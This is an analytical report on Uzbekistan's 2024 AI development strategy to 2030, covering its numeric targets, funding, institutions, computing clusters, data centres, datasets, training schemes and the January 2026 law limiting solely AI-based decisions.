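# Uzbekistan's Strategy for Developing Artificial Intelligence to 2030

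## What the October 2024 resolution orders and who must carry it out

President Shavkat Mirziyoyev approved Uzbekistan's Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030 on 14 October 2024 by signing Presidential Resolution No. PQ-358 (PP-358 in Russian, RP-358 in the English translation). The resolution has twelve clauses and three appendices. Appendix 1 is the strategy, with a table of numerical targets. Appendix 2 is an action plan of 21 tasks for 2024–2026, and Appendix 3 lists 25 kinds of data that ministries and other bodies must supply. The stated aim is to make Uzbekistan one of the world's leading users of AI (President of Uzbekistan, *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Most of the work falls to the Ministry of Digital Technologies (the Ministry).

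A presidential resolution is a binding legal act. Uzbekistan's constitution empowers the president to issue decrees, resolutions and orders that apply throughout the country, on the basis of the constitution and statutes. A resolution ranks below laws passed by parliament and above acts of the Cabinet of Ministers, so ministries must follow it and parliament does not vote on it. A decree is a separate form of presidential act, but English-language pages often use the two terms interchangeably. The Ministry's announcement, Gov.uz's *Presidential Decree "Approval of the Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Development until 2030"* (2024), uses both for PQ-358.

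### Origins

The strategy falls under an older and wider programme, "Digital Uzbekistan – 2030", which Mirziyoyev approved by decree in October 2020. *O‘zbekiston sun’iy intellektni qanday joriy qilmoqda?* (2026), an article by the state news agency UzA, describes that programme as one of several early steps. Others include IT Park, a state-backed scheme that gives registered technology companies tax benefits, and the move of public services to a single online portal. According to UzA, these steps left the country with a stock of digital data and a public used to online services.

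Uzbekistan adopted a legal act on AI on 17 February 2021. *Resolution About Measures for Creation of Conditions for the Accelerated Implementation* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes it as the country's first on the subject. In it, the President of Uzbekistan (2021) approved a programme for 2021–2022 whose priorities included drafting an AI strategy. The strategy came almost two years after the programme's term ended.

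Other parts of the 2021 resolution did produce results. According to the 2024 strategy, 15 universities and institutes introduced AI courses from the 2021/22 academic year, and 12 admitted 572 students to AI degrees from 2023/24 (510 undergraduate and 62 master's). The state opened a platform for public datasets and ran experimental projects in farming, banking, transport, health and other fields. It also set up a research institute for digital technologies and AI, which, according to the Tashkent Times, merged two existing university centres.

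The push for a full strategy came on 13 August 2024, when Mirziyoyev attended a presentation on AI and startups and ordered a strategy, a two-year programme of projects and an AI centre, according to Podrobno.uz's *The President ordered the creation of the Center for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to launch $10 million venture fund to boost startup ecosystem* (2024) reports that he reviewed a draft of the strategy, so officials had probably already started writing it. The formal mandate came in Decree PF-132 of 30 August, which turned promises from the president's fourth "open dialogue" with entrepreneurs into government tasks. The strategy became law six weeks later. Its origins in a meeting with entrepreneurs may help explain why the resolution's first target is a sales figure.

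### The targets

Clause 1 of the resolution lists four goals for 2030: $1.5 billion of AI-based software and services, AI in 10% of the services on the public services portal (my.gov.uz), ten research laboratories along with high-performance servers, and a place in the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index, a yearly country ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. The full table has eleven rows, with interim targets for 2026 and 2028. A dash means the table gives no baseline.

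| Indicator | Baseline | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity in state data centres set aside for AI (%) | – | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| AI-based software products and services ($ million) | 10 | 200 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Statistical and sectoral datasets on the Open Data Portal | 5,777 | 7,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Interagency datasets opened for AI projects | 16 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| AI-based share of services on the public services portal (%) | – | 1 | 5 | 10 |
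| AI projects in sectors and industries | – | 57 | 100 | 185 |
| IT Park residents working in AI | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| AI specialists trained | 572 | 650 | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI laboratories | – | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Professors with scientific degrees in AI at IT universities | – | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Rank in the readiness index | 87 | 75 | 65 | 50 |

These targets vary a lot in ambition. The software target requires 150-fold growth in about six years, which means more than doubling every year on average. The fastest growth comes first, from $10 million to $200 million by 2026. The target for trained specialists requires less than a doubling.

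They are also loosely defined. Each row has a unit, but the table doesn't explain how to count it. "Software products and services created based on artificial intelligence" could mean export earnings, all sales, or any product with an AI feature, and the total will depend heavily on which definition is used. The baseline of 572 trained specialists equals the number of students universities had admitted to AI degrees, so it seems to count people who had only started their training. It is also unclear whether the later figures in that row are yearly intakes or running totals.

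The rank is the only indicator that an outside body measures. The baseline of 87th comes from the 2023 edition of the index, according to a Ministry booklet on the strategy on Gov.uz. Uzbekistan fell eight places in that edition, scoring 43.79 points against a world average of 44.94. Neighbouring Kazakhstan came 72nd. The booklet attributes Uzbekistan's result mainly to a low score for the technology sector.

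The Ministry appears in every row as a responsible body, usually alongside others. For example, it shares responsibility for the portal target with the Ministry of Justice, and for the targets on specialists, laboratories and professors with the Ministry of Higher Education, Science and Innovation. It has sole responsibility for just one target, the number of AI firms in IT Park.

### Money, institutions and accountability

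Clause 3 sets five priority areas. Banks should use AI to prevent fraud, judge creditworthiness and forecast markets. The tax and customs services should use it to shrink the shadow economy and spot suspicious shipments. In health care, the priorities are diagnosis, choice of treatment, medical images and patient data. In agriculture, they are forecasting yields and monitoring crops and livestock. In energy, the priority is managing supply and demand. Appendix 1 covers a much wider range of uses, including checking the weight and contents of railway wagons and serving museum visitors.

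To pay for this, the Reconstruction and Development Fund, a state investment fund, must lend the Ministry $50 million without interest for five years from 1 January 2025. The Ministry must repay the loan from the Digital Technologies Development Fund, another state fund, or from any other lawful source. Repayment is therefore due around the start of 2030, before anyone can know whether the 2030 targets have been met. A loan is an odd way to fund the Ministry's AI projects, which are largely public services that earn no revenue, and the next round of funding mostly dropped loans.

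The Coordination Commission for the "Digital Uzbekistan – 2030" programme, under Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov, steers the projects. Ministries and agencies propose projects, the Ministry compiles a list (it had until 1 December 2024), and the Commission reviews and approves it. The Commission must also ensure that there is a method for measuring the social and economic effect of projects that use the loan, and that the projects run openly and on a competitive basis. It reviews progress at its meetings and can change both the project list and the list of data that ministries supply.

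The Cabinet of Ministers did not approve a list of priority projects for 2025–2026 until 10 July 2025, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to integrate AI into healthcare, courts, and public services*. The news site Yuz.uz reports that the list has 64 projects for organisations under the Ministry and 22 for other ministries and agencies. The Ministry's own organisations therefore have about three quarters of the projects, though other ministries take part in many of them. The projects on the list include software that forecasts demand for medicines, a pilot that predicts wheat and cotton yields, and a trial of the UzFace identification system at the entrances to Tashkent's railway stations.

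Clause 7 creates the Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Economy (the AI Center) from an existing research body of the Ministry. Government bodies, local authorities and state-owned enterprises must open their information systems and databases to the AI Center when it asks, except for legally protected data. It gets a building in Tashkent rent-free. Its additional funding comes from the Digital Technologies Development Fund, from contracts with customers, and from selling shares in startups, which it can acquire in return for technical infrastructure. It should eventually cover its own costs. The AI Center must also carry out expert reviews of AI systems, and it would have a conflict of interest if these came from its customers or from startups in which it holds a stake. None of the twelve clauses separates its review work from its commercial work.

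The resolution has a separate clause on banks because the president wants banking to be an advanced sector in AI. The Central Bank's Project and Process Management Service and its Cybersecurity Center must apply AI to fraud, payment systems and risk. Commercial banks with a state shareholding must run three kinds of AI projects, covering better customer service, credit and risk assessment, and automation together with security. Under the action plan, each of these banks must also send at least one digitalisation manager abroad every year for AI training.

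Clause 12 makes the minister, Sherzod Shermatov, personally accountable for carrying out the resolution. It gives oversight to Prime Minister Aripov, whose own Commission approves the programme's project list. The resolution sets no penalty for missing a target and requires no public progress report. The lower house of parliament provided some scrutiny on 24 November 2026, when it heard Shermatov report on the state of AI projects, according to UzA's *Sunʼiy intellektni rivojlantirişda qanday çoralar körilmoqda?* (2026).

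*The implementation of artificial intelligence technologies to be elevated* (President of Uzbekistan, 2025), an official summary of a meeting on 21 October 2025, announced that the deputy ministers in charge of digitalisation would also be responsible for AI, and that khokims (governors and mayors) would get AI advisers. By August 2026 officials had selected 222 advisers from 500 candidates.

### The action plan and its expiry

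The action plan has 21 tasks in four groups: six on law and institutions; five on standards and international cooperation; two on computing and data infrastructure; and eight on skills, state services and international rankings. Each task has a list of steps, a deadline or period, and responsible bodies.

Task 4, for example, is the creation of the AI Center. The Ministry had to draft the legal act by December 2024, agree the draft with other bodies by February 2025 and submit it to the Cabinet in March 2025. The task does not include the Cabinet's decision or set a deadline for it. That decision came in the July 2025 resolution on priority projects, four months after the last date in the plan. According to Dgov.uz's *Implementation and Use of AI*, the resolution also provides for the creation of the AI Center.

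Six of the 21 tasks end with a document being sent to the Cabinet, including those on ethical rules, personal data and the country's place in international rankings. A ministry can complete such a task on time without changing anything outside the government's own files. Other tasks require more tangible results, such as the purchase of a GPU cluster (linked servers with the chips mostly used to train and run AI models) by April 2026. None of the 21 tasks mentions IT Park, startups or software sales, so the plan contains no steps of its own towards the $1.5 billion target, the most ambitious part of the strategy.

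All the dated tasks end by the close of 2026, four years before the final targets are due. Only a few tasks have no end date, chiefly the scholarships abroad, the training of bank managers and the yearly courses for officials. No AI action plan for 2027 onwards appears to have been published by early December 2026. UzA's *O‘zbekistonda davlat boshqaruvini yanada rivojlantirishning aniq maqsadlari belgilandi* (2026) describes the closest equivalent, a presidential resolution of 8 July 2026 with tasks and roadmaps for 2026–2028. That resolution promotes AI in the state administration, but it concerns digital government and does not replace the AI action plan.

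### What October 2025 added

A year after the strategy, Mirziyoyev set further targets in Presidential Decree No. UP-189 of 22 October 2025, "On Additional Measures for the Further Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies". The decree calls for at least 100 AI projects in government, social services and the economy by the end of 2026. UzDaily's *President of Uzbekistan Approves Measures for AI Development* reports that 15 universities and institutes should have AI laboratories by the same date. By 2030 the country should attract more than $1 billion of foreign investment in AI infrastructure. The day before the decree, the president had set out the incentive for investors, a special regime in Karakalpakstan, the republic in the country's west. Anyone who invests over $100 million there gets electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, IT Park benefits and duty-free imports of equipment.

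The decree also gives state bodies incentives to use AI. Their use of it now counts toward their official digital transformation rating, and from March 2026 ministries compete twice a year for the best AI project. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to launch national AI portal and attract $1 billion in investments* also reports a yearly presidential award for AI startups, with a $1 million prize fund, and a government portal, ai.gov.uz, which was due by the end of 2025.

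Yuz.uz describes an act that took effect days later, on 31 October 2025, and takes a further $100 million from the Reconstruction and Development Fund for 2026–2027. The site does not name the act, but it is almost certainly Presidential Resolution PP-320 of 30 October 2025, "On Additional Measures to Support Projects Based on Artificial Intelligence Technologies". The *Decree atlas*, an online catalogue of Uzbek legislation, lists the resolution under that title and date.

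Half of the $100 million is a grant for AI in government agencies, with priority for projects of social value. The other half is invested equally in the capital of two venture funds, and the Reconstruction and Development Fund receives a stake in return. One is IT Park Ventures, the state venture fund. Its investments can be small, and IT Park reports that it put $100,000 into a maker of AI cameras for shops. The other is a "Fund of Funds", which invests through other funds. This is probably UzVC, a body under the Ministry of Economy and Finance that IT Park calls the country's first fund of funds.

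The Coordination Commission distributes the money and sets a yearly budget by industry, region and project. State bodies had until 1 December 2025 to submit proposals. To receive funds, a project must either have a contract with a company on the register established by the October 2025 decree or, if the project is not on that register, win an open competition. All the bodies that examine a project's technical documents must do so at the same time, within 15 days. The minister told parliament in November 2026 that work had begun on more than 100 projects with the Fund's money.

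The decree's goals are much higher than those in the 2024 table. It calls for 100 projects and 15 laboratories, compared with 57 and six in the table for 2026. Even for 2030, the table requires fewer than 15 laboratories. The project figures may not measure the same thing, since the table counts projects "implemented" and Kun.uz refers to projects "launched".

None of this seems to have formally changed the 2024 table. The English text of the resolution on the state's legal database marks no amendments, though it is an unofficial translation and could lag behind the Uzbek original. Later acts repeat some of the old numbers. UzA's *2028-yil yakuniga qadar davlat axborot tizimlarini ishlab chiqish va ekspluatatsiya qilish xarajatlari* (2026) shows that the July 2026 resolution on digital government keeps the portal target of 10% by the end of 2030. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks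 defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) summarises a presentation on 7 August 2026 that repeated the $1.5 billion and the top-50 rank. The presentation also included a plan for "more than 200 new AI projects" where the table has 185, but a presentation does not amend a resolution. The laboratory target now differs most from the table. UzA's *Raqamli texnologiyalar va sunʼiy intellekt* (2026) reported on 3 December that 21 universities and institutes were getting a laboratory.

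In late July 2026 the Ministry announced a new presidential decree under which the government will update the AI strategy and "Digital Uzbekistan – 2030" and align them. Gov.uz's *Strategic Planning and State Oversight in the Digital Technologies Sector* (2026) mentions more than 15 laboratories and repeats the figure of 10% of portal services, but gives no new table of indicators and no date for one. Until a new table appears, the 2024 figures remain the formal benchmark, including those that are already out of date.

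## Computing power, data and trained people

In October 2025, a year into the strategy, the President of Uzbekistan's office acknowledged that the country's computers could run only small AI projects and that ministries kept their data on different servers in different formats. *乌兹别克斯坦人工智能行业发展研究报告* (2026), a study of Uzbekistan's AI industry on a Shanghai government website, also names data and computing power as key bottlenecks. The number of trained people is harder to assess because the official figures cover very different things.

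### The GPU cluster

The resolution gave the Ministry until 1 May 2026 to launch computing capacity for AI projects. That day, the President of Uzbekistan's *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (2026) described a $24 million GPU cluster as already "established". Later official accounts date its launch at the state's Digital Government data centre to July. The Ministry therefore seems to have missed the deadline by about two months, though the cluster must have been working before its official launch, because it appears in a world ranking for June.

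That ranking, TOP500 (2026), is a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. It puts the cluster 321st, as officials reported, but another page on the same site, *Ministry of Digital Technologies of the Republic of Uzbekistan* (TOP500, 2026), gives 320th for June and 343rd for November. The cluster didn't get slower between the two lists, so faster machines must have pushed it down.

The machine consists of Nvidia DGX B200 servers with eight GPUs each. TOP500 lists 20,736 processor cores, which is consistent with 16 servers, or 128 GPUs. The machine reached 4.45 petaflops (million billion calculations per second) on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Kazakhstan's state cluster has 64 servers and ranked 86th in the world in November 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*.

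Within a month the cluster was running at 90% of capacity, which the President of Uzbekistan's office took as a sign of high demand. That is plausible, but a few teams training models could fill its 128 GPUs, and officials have not published a breakdown of users. Private firms still struggle to get cheap computing power, according to Euronews' *Инфраструктурный рывок в сфере ИИ приносит $6 млрд инвестиций в дата-центры* (2026).

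Uzbekistan has several smaller machines. A cluster for health care has 16 Nvidia H200 cards, the equivalent of two eight-GPU servers. Tashkent University of Information Technologies received a GPU cluster in July 2026. The Tashkent Times reports that the Cabinet also ordered the Ministry to buy a cluster for INHA University in Tashkent by 1 June 2026, but it is unclear whether the machine arrived.

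Officials have announced a confusing series of sums for computing equipment:

| Date | Sum | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 million | Allocated for "16 supercomputers", with twice as much to follow in 2026 |
| May 2026 | $45 million | Further equipment planned by the end of 2026 |
| August 2026 | $24 million | Equipment in operation |
| August 2026 | $70 million | Proposed for expanding the existing cluster |
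| November 2026 | $8 million | Contract signed for health and education servers |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake because they may overlap. The "16 supercomputers" are probably the 16 servers in the July cluster, which cost about half of the $50 million. The August proposal may replace the May plan. Alternatively, the $70 million may be the total for both stages, since $24 million and $45 million come to $69 million, but the Uzbek text in UzA's *Sun’iy intellekt ekotizimini rivojlantirish bo‘yicha ustuvor vazifalar belgilandi* (2026) also describes it as another $70 million. The firm figures are the $24 million of working equipment and the $8 million contract.

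When the minister reported to parliament on 24 November, deputies called for 24 servers with 192 GPUs by the end of the year, UzA reports. That is 50% more than the July cluster has. They also want a new cluster of more than 7 exaflops in 2027, but UzA doesn't give the numerical precision, and the figure means little without it. In the 64-bit arithmetic used for the TOP500 list, 7 exaflops would be almost 1,600 times the July cluster's score, so deputies are very unlikely to have meant 64-bit performance.

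AI models mostly run on shorter numbers, which GPUs process much faster. Nvidia advertises 72 petaflops for a DGX B200 server in 8-bit arithmetic and 144 in 4-bit. Seven exaflops would take about 97 servers (nearly 780 GPUs) at 8 bits, or about 49 servers (390 GPUs) at 4 bits. At the July cluster's price of roughly $1.5 million per server, the 49 servers would cost about $73 million. That is close to the $70 million proposed in August, so the deputies may have had that expansion in mind.

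A later project, a research centre planned for the city of Nurafshon, will take much longer. It will have 200 GPUs, six laboratories and a startup campus and will cost $200 million in total. Construction runs from 2027 to 2031, so part of the centre will be finished only after the strategy ends in 2030.

### Private data centres

The government is relying on foreign investors for much larger computing capacity. The most advanced private project is TAS-1, a data centre in Tashkent that the Saudi company DataVolt has been building since May 2024 and plans to open in late 2026. It has a design capacity of 12 megawatts (MW), according to the Shanghai study. StartupScene's *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre* lists four development lenders financing the project, including the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The mobile operator Beeline Uzbekistan has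 signed a memorandum that could make it a major tenant.

The plans beyond TAS-1 are much larger. According to StartupScene, the Ministry expects a foreign partner to put another $5 billion into two data centres of 250 MW each by 2030. The president's office describes what appears to be the same 500 MW as a $3 billion DataVolt project that has already begun. Shanghai LinkWise, a Chinese company, is investing $3.5 billion in a GPU centre in Karakalpakstan, according to *Power, Pathways, and Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Meirkhanova, 2026).

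First Deputy Minister Oleg Pekos gave the national total as $6 billion and 800 MW by 2030, according to TURKSAM's *Uzbekistan to attract USD6 billion in AI investments by 2030*. Euronews reported commitments of $6 billion in September 2026. But the $5 billion and LinkWise's $3.5 billion together exceed that, so the totals must leave something out or use different estimates. Even $6 billion would be six times the October 2025 decree's goal for foreign investment. The capacity now under construction at TAS-1 is 1.5% of the promised 800 MW.

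Karakalpakstan is meant to attract most of the rest through its special regime for large investors. At the promised 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock would pay about $44 million a year for electricity. If the power costs more than 5 cents to supply, the state or other consumers will have to cover the difference.

The government plans a technology park in Karakalpakstan's Nukus district, with data centres totalling 1 gigawatt (GW) of capacity. UzA's *Qoraqalpog‘istonda 1 GVt quvvatli data-markazlar tashkil etiladi* (2026) reports that a new substation and high-voltage lines will connect the park to 3.3 GW of wind farms. The first stage of the power works is due in the second half of 2027, and full capacity a year later. The Ministry of Energy says the works will meet the data centres' needs without affecting supplies to households and the rest of the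 economy.

That promise will be hard to keep with wind alone. The wind farms would have to run at 30% of their capacity on average to match constant demand of 1 GW, and on calm days the data centres would need storage or power from the national grid. At a constant 1 GW, the data centres would use nearly 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, almost as much as the 9 billion in a projection Meirkhanova cites for all of Uzbekistan's data centres by 2035. Either the projection is far too low, or its makers don't expect the Nukus park to run at full capacity.

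Worn equipment, power losses and limited capacity weaken the grid across Central Asia, according to Meirkhanova. Uzbekistan plans to more than double its generating capacity to 59 GW and build about 9,000 kilometres of transmission lines. In Kazakhstan, the operator of a 100 MW data centre is considering building its own power plant because the grid can't guarantee a reliable enough supply. Investors in Karakalpakstan could also have to pay for their own plants, which would reduce the appeal of cheap electricity there.

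Water has received less attention. UzA's account of the Nukus project covers power lines and wind farms but gives no figure for cooling water, and Meirkhanova's analysis doesn't discuss it. Water use matters because Karakalpakstan is a dry region that has already suffered from the shrinking of the Aral Sea. How much water the project needs will depend heavily on its cooling system. TAS-1 uses liquid cooling, which can recirculate the same liquid, but this doesn't show how much water a far larger site in a hotter, drier place would need.

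Data centres also need good connections to their customers. Most of Central Asia's internet traffic passes through Russia, and only 22% of Uzbekistan's independently run networks exchange traffic locally, so much domestic traffic travels abroad and back. A cable under the Caspian Sea, due by late 2026, should provide another route to Europe. No hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, such as Google or Amazon, operates in the region. Meirkhanova argues that strict rules on keeping data inside a country can discourage such companies if the rules come before reliable power and connections.

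### American chips and Chinese models

Uzbekistan's main computing cluster and its planned ones depend on American technology. In November 2025 the country announced a partnership with Nvidia. IT Park's *The Republic of Uzbekistan Launches Major AI Initiative with NVIDIA* describes up to about 1 MW of computing in two clusters, one for education and research and the other for digital government, health care and industry. The Times of Central Asia notes that these clusters must comply with export controls. The US government can therefore influence how quickly Uzbekistan adds computing power.

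The Ministry also signed a memorandum with DataVolt and the American company Oracle in June 2026, Trend reports. In November the minister and Oracle discussed a cloud reserved for the state and a version that could also serve telecom operators and other businesses, according to UzA's *Özbekistonda bulutli texnologiyalar infratuzilmasi rivojlantiriladi* (2026). Control over national data was one of the main topics. Neither the memorandum nor the talks commit Oracle to building anything.

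Uzbekistan has also joined a Chinese initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It was among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The president wants to use membership to bring in large language models, run joint projects with foreign companies and train specialists.

WAICO membership may conflict with access to American technology. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) cites a Reuters report about a draft State Department note. Under the draft, countries that want wider access to American AI technology through the US programme Pax Silica would have to stay out of WAICO. Presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev responded that Uzbekistan wanted both America's advanced chips and models and China's much cheaper open-source models.

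That combination works well technically. An open model is a file that anyone can download, and a Chinese one can run on the Nvidia cluster in Tashkent without Chinese hardware. The political risk lies mainly with the chips. Uzbekistan can keep using a downloaded model if relations with China worsen, but every expansion of the cluster requires new equipment that the United States can refuse to license. LinkWise's centre could be particularly sensitive if a Chinese company wants to equip it with American GPUs.

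### Data

Ministries had until 1 May 2025 to supply the data listed in Appendix 3. The Ministry then had until 1 September 2025 to combine it in a "Big Data" database for AI projects and research. This timetable doesn't fit the resolution's own action plan, which allows until June 2026 to start the servers that would hold the database.

The 25 entries cover subjects from soil composition to bus passengers. The Ministry of Health must supply 20,000 images of organs from CT, mammography, MRI and similar scans, which could help train software to detect disease. The construction ministry must supply 10,000 images of cracks in buildings, and the National Agency for Social Protection must provide 15,000 images and videos of sign language. Personal-data law applies to all 25 entries.

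The list is less demanding than it looks. Its volume column has no units, so "5,000" for data on motor vehicles could mean records, files or something else. The Ministry of Health is responsible for seven of the 25 entries, all due only after an "information system" exists, and the list sets no date for that system. The list also doesn't require labels, such as a doctor's finding attached to a scan, which would make the scan much more useful for training a diagnostic model.

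There is little sign that the shared database opened on time. In October 2025, after the deadline, the president ordered officials to move 55 databases into a single data centre by the end of the year and integrate all the others in 2026. By May 2026 the plan was to organise more than 130 databases in health, energy, transport, customs and other fields, and let AI models work with them in one environment. In August the president ordered an inventory of ministries' data and checks on whether it is complete, reliable and compatible. Such an inventory would normally come before a shared database, so the Ministry is probably still at an early stage.

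Progress on the Uzbek language corpus has been more visible. The president called for it in October 2025 so that AI systems would understand the language and reflect the national culture. Thirteen months later, the minister reported that it held 6.5 million documents, with 6.1 billion words and 20 billion tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text. The ratio of more than three tokens per word suggests that the Ministry counted them with a tool that breaks Uzbek words into small fragments, which means the language takes more computing power to process.

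Twenty billion tokens are too few to train a leading general-purpose model from scratch, which takes trillions. They could be very useful for improving the Uzbek of an existing model, possibly an open Chinese one. Their value depends largely on the quality of the texts and on whether universities and private firms can use them, and the minister's figures don't show either. The strategy also calls for collections of Uzbek speech and video.

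### People

The strategy aims to have 1,000 trained AI specialists by 2030. The much larger "Five Million AI Leaders" programme grew out of an earlier scheme for one million. According to the minister, more than 1.6 million young people had completed its training and received certificates by November 2026.

Most of these people are not specialists in the usual sense. In May 2026 the programme had over 1 million participants at the basic level, over 300,000 at the intermediate level and 1,500 at the professional level, so only about one in 900 had reached the professional level. In *Šéf uzbeckej AI pre HN* (Novotný, 2026), the Ministry's AI specialist Fachriddin Chakimov spoke of raising five million "prompters" (people who can give an AI system useful instructions), which is a better description than "leaders".

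The official announcements do not give the required hours, pass mark or form of examination for certificates at any level, and officials do not appear to have published these elsewhere, so it is hard to tell what certificate holders can do. UzDaily reported in August 2025 that the online platform aistudy.ai offered free AI courses from the United Arab Emirates. Courses like these can teach many people to use AI tools, but the number of certificates is a poor measure of how many people can build or check an AI system.

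The programme is also slowing. The official total rose from more than 1.5 million in early August to more than 1.6 million in late November, or very roughly 30,000 a month. In August the president gave officials two years to reach five million. Meeting that target would now take about 165,000 a month.

Programmes for more advanced training are much smaller. The action plan reserves five extra scholarship places for AI degrees at leading foreign universities, on top of existing quotas. New Uzbekistan University (2025) describes a larger scheme that sends the 100 best computer science teachers, along with promising officials, abroad for short courses every year. The university was also to train 100 instructors in 2025 and 1,300 in 2026, who would then train other teachers. Uzbekistan is also increasing the number of state-funded places in AI and related subjects at its own universities by 35%.

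Officials are getting separate courses. By August 2026, 900 managers, more than 3,000 civil servants, 1,000 bank employees and 200 of the new advisers to governors and mayors had completed them. Training these groups is far more manageable than training five million people, and they will decide which AI systems the state buys.

Sources give different numbers of AI laboratories. The 2024 action plan named six institutions that should have one by the end of 2026. In August 2026 the president's office referred to "more than 20" laboratories, but in November the minister told parliament that three had opened at universities. In December UzA reported that 21 institutions were getting a laboratory, which suggests that the August figure included planned ones. It may also have included laboratories outside universities. The minister's figure of three is half the number the table requires for 2026,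 although the table also allows laboratories at research institutes.

A laboratory can also be used more for teaching than for research. The new cluster at Tashkent University of Information Technologies has an AI laboratory, a prototyping room and a lecture room, according to UzA's *TATUda “Sun’iy intellekt klasteri” ochildi* (2026). Students use them to work on AI, 3D design, connected devices and startups. This training is valuable, but the strategy's target is for "scientific laboratories", and officials have not reported what research the new ones have produced.

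The most basic shortages are in schools. Computing lessons were due to start covering AI in the 2026/27 school year, and the president announced a textbook written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The minister has since reported seven new textbooks for schools and three for universities, all in use from that year. But a government assessment in May 2026 found that 69% of schools had no Wi-Fi, 5,000 computer rooms were outdated and 2,000 schools had no computer room.

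A school without Wi-Fi may still have a wired connection, so the 69% figure doesn't measure how many schools are offline. The lack of computer rooms is a clearer obstacle, because pupils in schools without them can read about AI but can't practise with it in class. The president's office set 2030 as the date for modernising 16,000 computer rooms and providing free Wi-Fi, so many pupils will finish school before the equipment arrives.

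## Legal and ethical rules for AI

When the strategy appeared in October 2024, no Uzbek statute defined AI. The strategy called for laws based on foreign practice, ethical guidelines, better rules on collecting and storing data, and national standards aligned with international ones. It said very little about what any of these should contain. The action plan gave each a deadline:

| Task | Final step in the plan | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
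|---|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | Send the Cabinet a plan for drafting new legal acts | June 2025 | No public sign of the plan |
| Ethical rules | Send the Cabinet a draft | January 2026 | The minister approved rules on 24 February 2026 |
| Personal data in AI | Send the Cabinet a draft legal act | December 2025 | A law of January 2026 sets penalties, but no separate act is known |
| New national standards | Approve them | End of 2026 | No public sign of approval |
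| Nine existing standards | Revise them to match international ones | End of 2026 | No public sign of completion |

The ethical rules came closest to the timetable. The plan required an agreed draft in December 2025, and the Ministry held a public consultation on a draft from 2 to 12 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Technologies closes consultation on draft rules and principles*. Ten days is a short time to comment on rules for everyone who works with AI. The minister then approved the rules by his own order, although the plan called for a draft to go to the Cabinet. Prime Minister Aripov had promised ethical standards for 2025, according to Kun.uz's *Gov't to adopt ethical standards for AI* (2025), and the government missed that deadline by less than two months.

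It is less clear whether the Ministry completed the personal data task. The law of January 2026 deals with personal data, but it began as a bill from a group of deputies. The lower house had passed that bill in first reading by mid-April 2025, before the ministries' draft was due in May. The law may have made that draft unnecessary, or the ministries may still be working on it.

The action plan doesn't name the nine standards to be revised. It required seminars with foreign experts by November 2025. International AI standards already exist for subjects such as terminology and how organisations manage AI systems, so Uzbekistan could adopt many of them with few changes. This would help local firms sell abroad, but standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

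### The AI Center's reviews

Clause 7 of the President of Uzbekistan's resolution requires information systems and software that are based on AI or use it to undergo "expert evaluation" by the AI Center. The clause makes no exception for private products, so read literally, it covers a shop's chatbot as well as a ministry's system for detecting tax fraud. The AI Center could not examine every such product, so it will probably concentrate on state projects.

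The resolution sets no criteria or time limit for the reviews. It also doesn't specify whether a review must come before launch, what happens to a system that fails, or whether the developer can appeal. The AI Center doesn't appear to have published a procedure or any results. Without these, nobody outside the government can tell whether the reviews test for bias and errors or only check technical documents.

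The AI Center's right to use state databases doesn't fill this gap, because the stated purpose is "the development of artificial intelligence", not checking other people's systems. The clause gives reviewers no express right to see a private developer's model or training data. It also excludes "data protected by legal regulations", but it is unclear whether this covers all personal data or only secrets. If it covers only secrets, one state institution would have access to a great deal of information about citizens.

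### The law of January 2026

Mirziyoyev signed Law No. ZRU-1115 (O‘RQ-1115 in Uzbek) on 21 January 2026. It mainly amends the Law "On Informatization" and the administrative code, so Uzbekistan still has no separate AI act. Gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the law's main elements as a definition of AI, a limit on automated decisions, and a penalty for misusing personal data.

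The law defines AI almost exactly as the strategy does, as a set of technological solutions that imitate human knowledge and skills and achieve results comparable to human intellectual work on specific tasks. Both definitions are close to the one in Russia's 2019 AI strategy. The only difference is that Uzbekistan's strategy mentions independent learning in brackets, as part of the imitation, while the law lists it as a separate element. A court could therefore decide that a program with fixed rules, such as a points formula for social benefits, isn't AI because it doesn't learn. The limit on automated decisions then wouldn't apply to the program, even though a bad formula can do as much harm as a bad model.

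The most important rule in the Uzbek law is that nobody may make a legally significant decision about human rights and freedoms based solely on an AI system's conclusions. The European Union's data protection regulation has a similar rule, but it covers all automated processing, not just AI. Where the regulation allows exceptions, it generally gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Official summaries of the Uzbek law mention no such right.

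Because the rule restricts only decisions based "solely" on AI, an official can comply by approving every recommendation without exercising any judgement. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the strategy's call for "fully automating service delivery" in digital government. Software can probably issue a routine certificate on its own, but a refusal of benefits would need a human decision. Bank loans are less clear, because the summaries don't specify whether a refusal of credit counts as a decision about a person's rights.

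Anyone who unlawfully processes personal data with AI, or spreads such data through the media, telecoms networks or the internet, loses the equipment used and faces a fine of 50 to 100 times the base calculation value, a unit that Uzbek law uses for fines and fees. Kun.uz, citing the Ministry of Justice, puts the range at 20.6 million to 41.2 million soums, or very roughly $1,700 to $3,400. A bank or mobile operator could easily pay this, though it is a heavy fine for an individual.

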